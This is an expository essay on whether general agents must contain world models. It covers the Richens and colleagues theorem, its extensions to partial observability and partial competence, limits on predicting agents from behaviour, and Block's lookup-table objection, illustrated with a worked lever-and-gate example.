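The orbit networks only made forecasts, and a network could make the same forecasts using either forces or ellipses. An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach goals, so researchers can test more of its behaviour by setting it many goals and comparing its choices. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who observes its choices can work out how its environment behaves. This is the strongest case for behavioural tests, because the method needs no access to the agent's activations.

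*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea behind the proof to the good regulator theorem of 1970, according to which anything that controls a system well must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that the theorem showed only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller doesn't act at random, so even a controller that did the same thing in every situation could count as a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks took the opposing view in 1991, arguing that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model because the world is its own best model.

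### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a limited number of states, and the agent can choose between at least two actions. Each action leads to a new state with some probability, written

P(s′ | s, a)

where s is the current state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. These *transition probabilities* never change, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. It always knows which state it is in, and it never chooses at random.

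Richens and colleagues define a world model as an approximation of all the transition probabilities. This definition requires more than the stored board in Othello-GPT, because transition probabilities also describe the effects of each action.

A goal is a sequence of subgoals, and its *depth* is the number of subgoals. A goal can also include alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in several steps or find an engineer. To choose well, it has to compare its chance of completing every repair step with its chance of finding an engineer.

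The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80 percent of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.25 succeeds at least 60 percent of the time.

Under these conditions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

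|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For a probability of 0.3 and a perfect agent with goals of depth 21, the error is at most 0.145. With goals of depth 2,001, it is at most about 0.02 for an agent with a failure rate of 0.5, and 0.05 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. The estimate can therefore be accurate even if the agent often fails, as long as the agent stays within its failure rate on very long goals.

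### Finding a probability from ten tries

Suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.3, and a researcher wants to find this number from an agent's choices. The researcher asks the agent to press either a blue or a red button and then pull the lever ten times. If the agent pressed blue, it succeeds when the gate opens at most k times, and if it pressed red, it succeeds when the gate opens more than k times. The buttons don't affect the gate and only show which option the agent chose.

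This goal has a depth of 21. Each try has two subgoals, pulling the lever and getting a certain result, and the button adds one more.

The number of openings, X, follows a binomial distribution:

P(X ≤ k) = Σ C(10, r) × 0.3^r × 0.7^(10 − r), summed from r = 0 to k

C(10, r) is the number of ways to choose which r of the ten tries succeed.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better choice |
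|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | more than k |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | more than k |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | more than k |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | at most k |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | at most k |

As the researcher raises k, a perfect agent switches to "at most k" at k = 3. It would switch there for any probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the researcher learns that the probability is in that range. With 100 tries, the range would be about 0.01 wide. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state gives the whole model.

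An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 would have to switch at the same point. If it chose "at most 2", it would succeed with probability 0.38 at best, which is less than 80 percent of 0.62. An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could choose either alternative at k = 2, so it might switch at 2 or 3, which would make the estimate less certain.

The method can miss rare events entirely. If the gate opened only once in a hundred pulls, the chance of no openings in ten tries would be about 0.90. A perfect agent would choose "at most 0" straight away, as it would if the gate never opened. An agent that only pursues short goals therefore doesn't need to know about unlikely outcomes.

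An agent with only immediate goals may not need to know any of the probabilities. Suppose it has two levers and must open the gate on the next step. It only has to know which lever is better. If the levers are equally good, either choice is perfect, whether they work 30 percent of the time or 90 percent. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of an agent that is perfect at such goals place no limits on the transition probabilities. Repeated tries let the researcher compare the gate's chance of opening with a series of known thresholds, instead of only comparing one lever with another.

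### Agents that already had a model

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible results. They used simpler goals, which compare a run of successes with a run of failures. The gate opens with probability 0.3, so a perfect agent would rather aim for three failures in a row (0.7³ = 0.343) than for one success. But it would prefer one success to four failures in a row (0.7⁴ = 0.240). These two choices are enough to infer that the gate's probability of opening is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

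The researchers trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in the environment. The table gives the average error in the probabilities the researchers recovered.

| Maximum goal depth | After 500 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

For comparison, if an action has five possible results, their average probability is 0.2. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of the agents. The method still worked well for the agents with more training, which suggests that good average performance may be enough for the method to work.

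However, each of these agents contained an explicit model. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from its training steps and used them to make its choices. The experiment shows that the method can recover a model known to be there, but it doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own models. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times on average. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 observations gives an average error of about 0.03, which is close to the best figure in the table.

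### When the agent can't see everything

The original theorem doesn't cover hidden causes, because the agent can always see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that sometimes choose at random and to environments that are partly hidden.

If an agent's choices are partly random, a researcher looks for the point where it becomes more likely to choose one alternative than the other. This works only if the agent's failure rate is below 0.5, because an agent that tossed a coin between "at most k" and "more than k" would fail half the time without knowing anything about the gate. The guarantee is also weaker than for an agent whose choices aren't random. With 1,000 tries, a probability of 0.3 and a failure rate of 0.4, the maximum error rises from about 0.019 to 0.030.

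The result for hidden environments is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that moves at random will eventually pull the lever ten times without ever knowing where it is. The only decision it has to make is which button to press at the start, and choosing well requires knowing how likely the gate is to open.

This works only because the researcher describes the goals in terms of the true states, including those the agent can't see, so the agent could reach a goal without noticing. As Cifuentes points out, if the goals involved only what the agent observes, the agent could be perfect without knowing the hidden probabilities. The result might also fail if the agent had to reach its goals quickly, since wandering at random would no longer be a good strategy.

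When goals are described in terms of the true states, they can refer to latent causes such as mass. In the seesaw example, a goal might be that the beam tips left at least seven times while the left box is heavier. An agent that is good at such goals must already connect the words "left box is heavier" with something it can't see. Its choices could show that it knows how mass affects tipping, but not that it discovered mass for itself. The theorem also wouldn't apply if the masses were fixed, because it requires that the agent be able to get from any state to any other.

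*What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) comes closer to the problem of latent causes by considering agents that bet on future observations. An agent can do well on bets that separate two histories only if its memory distinguishes them. But good results on fair bets don't reveal the underlying probabilities. On the seesaw, the chance that the next tip is to the left is 0.76 or 0.57, depending on the direction of the first. The agent should bet on "left" in both cases, so its bets wouldn't show whether it distinguishes the two histories. Bets with a different threshold, such as 0.6, would show this, because only one of the two chances is above it.

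Even exact probabilities for every observation might not reveal the hidden cause. A twisted pivot that favours the left side could cause the same tipping as a heavier box on the left. An agent that represented the pivot would place the same bets as one that represented the mass, until someone swapped the boxes.

### Two models behind the same choices

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied this problem for agents whose choices do depend on an internal causal model. They assumed that the model correctly predicts the effects of the agent's choices in the training conditions. An observer sees those choices and their results, and tries to predict what the agent will do when the conditions change.

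In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. The patients' blood pressure also affects whether they recover. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient, and the system has to treat people who are also taking a drug that makes everyone's blood pressure healthy. Two models fit everything that happened before the drug. Each cell in the last three columns shows first whether the patient recovers on A, then whether they recover on B.

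| Patient | Blood pressure without the drug | Without the drug | With the drug, model 1 | With the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | healthy | no, yes | no, yes | no, yes |
| 2 | unhealthy | no, yes | no, no | yes, no |
| 3 | unhealthy | yes, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| 4 | healthy | yes, yes | yes, yes | yes, yes |
| 5 | unhealthy | no, no | no, yes | yes, no |
| *Recover* | | *2 on A, 3 on B* | *1 on A, 4 on B* | *4 on A, 2 on B* |

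Without the drug, the models make the same predictions, and a system that uses either one will choose B. With the drug, a system that uses model 1 will choose B, and one that uses model 2 will choose A. Nobody can tell from a system's earlier choices which treatment it will choose with the drug, because neither the system nor the observer has seen patients 2, 3 and 5 with healthy blood pressure.

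Past behaviour still limits what the system could believe. Patients 1 and 4 always had healthy blood pressure, and B helps one more of them than A. In the worst case for B, the other three patients all recover on A and none recover on B. The best case is the reverse. B's advantage could be anywhere from (1 − 3)/5 = −0.4 to (1 + 3)/5 = 0.8. If four of the five patients had always had healthy blood pressure, and B helped two more of them than A, the advantage would be between 0.2 and 0.6, so an observer could be sure that the system would not choose A.

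Bellot and colleagues worked out in general when an observer can rule out a choice in this way. Ruling one out is easier if the new condition was already common in training, or if the observer has seen the agent in several environments. But if the agent is told that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much of the agent's past behaviour they have seen.

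These results are consistent with the theorem about general agents. If giving the blood pressure drug were one of the system's own actions, the transition probabilities would include the drug's effects, and the choices of a system that was good at enough goals would reveal them. The uncertainty comes from changes outside the environment in which the agent is competent.

Richens and colleagues give a similar limit for their own theorem. If two quantities in the environment's state change at the same time, the transition probabilities don't generally show which one affects the other. An agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing this, provided the environment stays as it is. An earlier theorem by two of the same researchers shows that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model if it can adapt to enough changes in the environment. Performing well under new conditions therefore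 requires more causal knowledge than performing well at new goals, and a model of latent causes is supposed to help with new conditions.

### Differences that don't matter

Some differences between internal models can never show up in behaviour, and it would be unreasonable to expect a test to detect them. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) describes a robot that moves a red block and a blue block. One model might store the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, and another might do the opposite. If the rest of the second model is adjusted to match, both models make the same predictions and decisions.

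A model is *strongly identifiable* if the available evidence determines it completely. It is *identifiable up to equivalence* if any two models that fit the evidence differ only in ways that don't matter:

same evidence from W₁ and W₂ ⇒ W₁ ~ W₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are the models, and ~ means they count as equivalent. A network that stored mass in ounces would be equivalent in this sense to one that stored it in grams.

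Whether two models are equivalent depends on what they are for. The two medical models are equivalent for patients who don't take the blood pressure drug, but not for those who do. Anyone who claims to have identified a network's internal model should therefore specify which changes the model is meant to handle.

### Agents that are good at only some goals

Real agents are good at some things and bad at others. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that this is unavoidable for any imperfect agent that chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone. For any failure rate below 1, there is some sufficiently long goal at which such an agent fails more often than that.

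Small losses can compound over a goal with many steps. If an agent's chance of success at each of 500 independent steps is 99 percent of the best possible, its chance of completing the whole sequence is less than 1 percent of the best possible.

This weakens one consequence of the original theorem. In principle, if the goals are long enough, a researcher can use the choices of any agent with a failure rate below 1 to model its environment as accurately as they want. But an imperfect agent of this kind can't maintain the same failure rate as the goals get longer, so at some point longer goals stop making the model more accurate.

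Lu and colleagues therefore look for accurate knowledge of individual transitions. They ask the agent to choose between making an event happen exactly r times and exactly r + 1 times, and check whether its choices fit the true probability. If the failure rate on goals about one transition is below 0.5, the error in the estimate for that transition is at most

1 / [2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)] + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

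For the gate, with n = 100 and a failure rate of 0.01, this is about 0.007. The guarantee holds even if the agent performs very badly elsewhere.

The researchers tried this in a maze with 625 states. When they put a key and a door in places where the agent's choices had passed the check, the agent consistently took a near-optimal route. When they put a pen and paper in places that had failed the check, it often got stuck in a loop. Here too, the agent planned its routes with an explicit model it had learned from limited experience.

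The check only works if the researcher knows the true probability or has a good estimate of it. It can confirm that an agent's choices agree with an environment people already understand, but it can't establish what the agent knows about an environment they don't understand.

Without such a check, poor choices are hard to interpret. Suppose an agent switches to "at most k" at k = 6 instead of k = 3. It might represent the gate's probability as about 0.6 and plan perfectly, or represent it correctly as 0.3 and compare the alternatives badly. Lu and colleagues proved that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, there is always a false model of the environment under which the same choices would look good. Richens and colleagues accept that their method can miss knowledge in an agent that plans poorly, and that a probe of its activations might find it.

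### A table of good choices

Even a perfect record doesn't show how the agent makes its choices. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block illustrated this problem with an imaginary machine that stores every sensible conversation up to a certain length. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could talk as sensibly as a person, but only by looking up its replies. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

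The same argument applies to the gate. An agent could contain only a table of goals and good first actions. For ten tries, the table lists the red button for k = 0, 1 and 2, and the blue button from k = 3 upwards. A researcher applying the extraction method to this agent would find that the gate opens with a probability of about 0.3, yet nothing inside the agent would represent a gate opening or predict what happens next.

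The theorem therefore shows what information an agent's choices contain, but not that the agent runs a model to make them. Richens and colleagues describe the limits of their result in much the same way. The table of choices contains the information, as a printed tide table does, but it isn't a working model.

The best reply is that such a table would be impossibly large. Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, meaning that the exponent grows exponentially. Even if each goal offers only two alternatives, an environment with 20 states and 5 actions has roughly 2^4200 goals of depth 21, or about 10^1264, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. A complete list of the environment's transition probabilities has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 entries. An agent of realistic size that can handle any of these goals must be calculating its choices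 from something much smaller than a table.

Block had already considered the objection about the machine's size, and replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle. This is a good answer to the question of what intelligence *means*, but a much weaker one to the question of whether a particular neural network, with a limited number of weights, contains a model.

The argument that a lookup table would be too large has a different weakness. The proof requires the agent to be good only at the goals used in the extraction, which makes the theorem stronger but also limits what a table would have to store. For ten tries and 2,000 possible transitions, it would need about 20,000 first choices, plus a few hundred entries for getting from each state to any other. This table would fit easily on any computer, so an agent that had passed tests on only these goals could still be using one.

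To rule out a table, researchers would have to test the agent on difficult goals that nobody could have listed in advance. Choosing goals at random from the full set wouldn't be enough, because many of them are easy. For example, a subgoal such as "eventually reach one of these 50 combinations of state and action", out of 100, takes little knowledge of the environment.

Ruling out a table wouldn't show that an agent simulates the gate. An agent that chooses correctly for any number of tries could follow the rule "choose 'at most k' if k is at least 0.3 times the number of tries", which is right or nearly right in every case. It would represent and use the gate's probability without simulating the gate. The goals used in the proof don't require anything more, because they repeat a single transition. An agent has more reason to run a model forward when it must combine many transitions in an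 order it hasn't met before, and the theorem's guarantee doesn't depend on goals of that kind.

An agent may also do well without relying on a forward model its designers gave it, which would explain how DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards despite poor forecasts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the parts that choose actions and estimate future rewards may contain predictive information that makes up for the poor model. These results don't conflict with the theorem, because the researchers tested each system on the one task it had learned, not on a wide range of goals.

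Researchers who can edit the agent's internals have a more direct way to distinguish a table from a model. If they changed the represented probability of the gate from 0.3 to 0.6, an agent with a model should change its choices in every goal that involves the gate, and for ten tries it should now switch at k = 6. With a table, they would have to change each entry separately. Richens and colleagues warn that arguments from such edits risk being circular, because they rely on the agent responding to an edit as it would to a real change in the world. But researchers can run the experiment without assuming this. If the agent's choices changed in some goals and not in others, that would be evidence against a single shared model.
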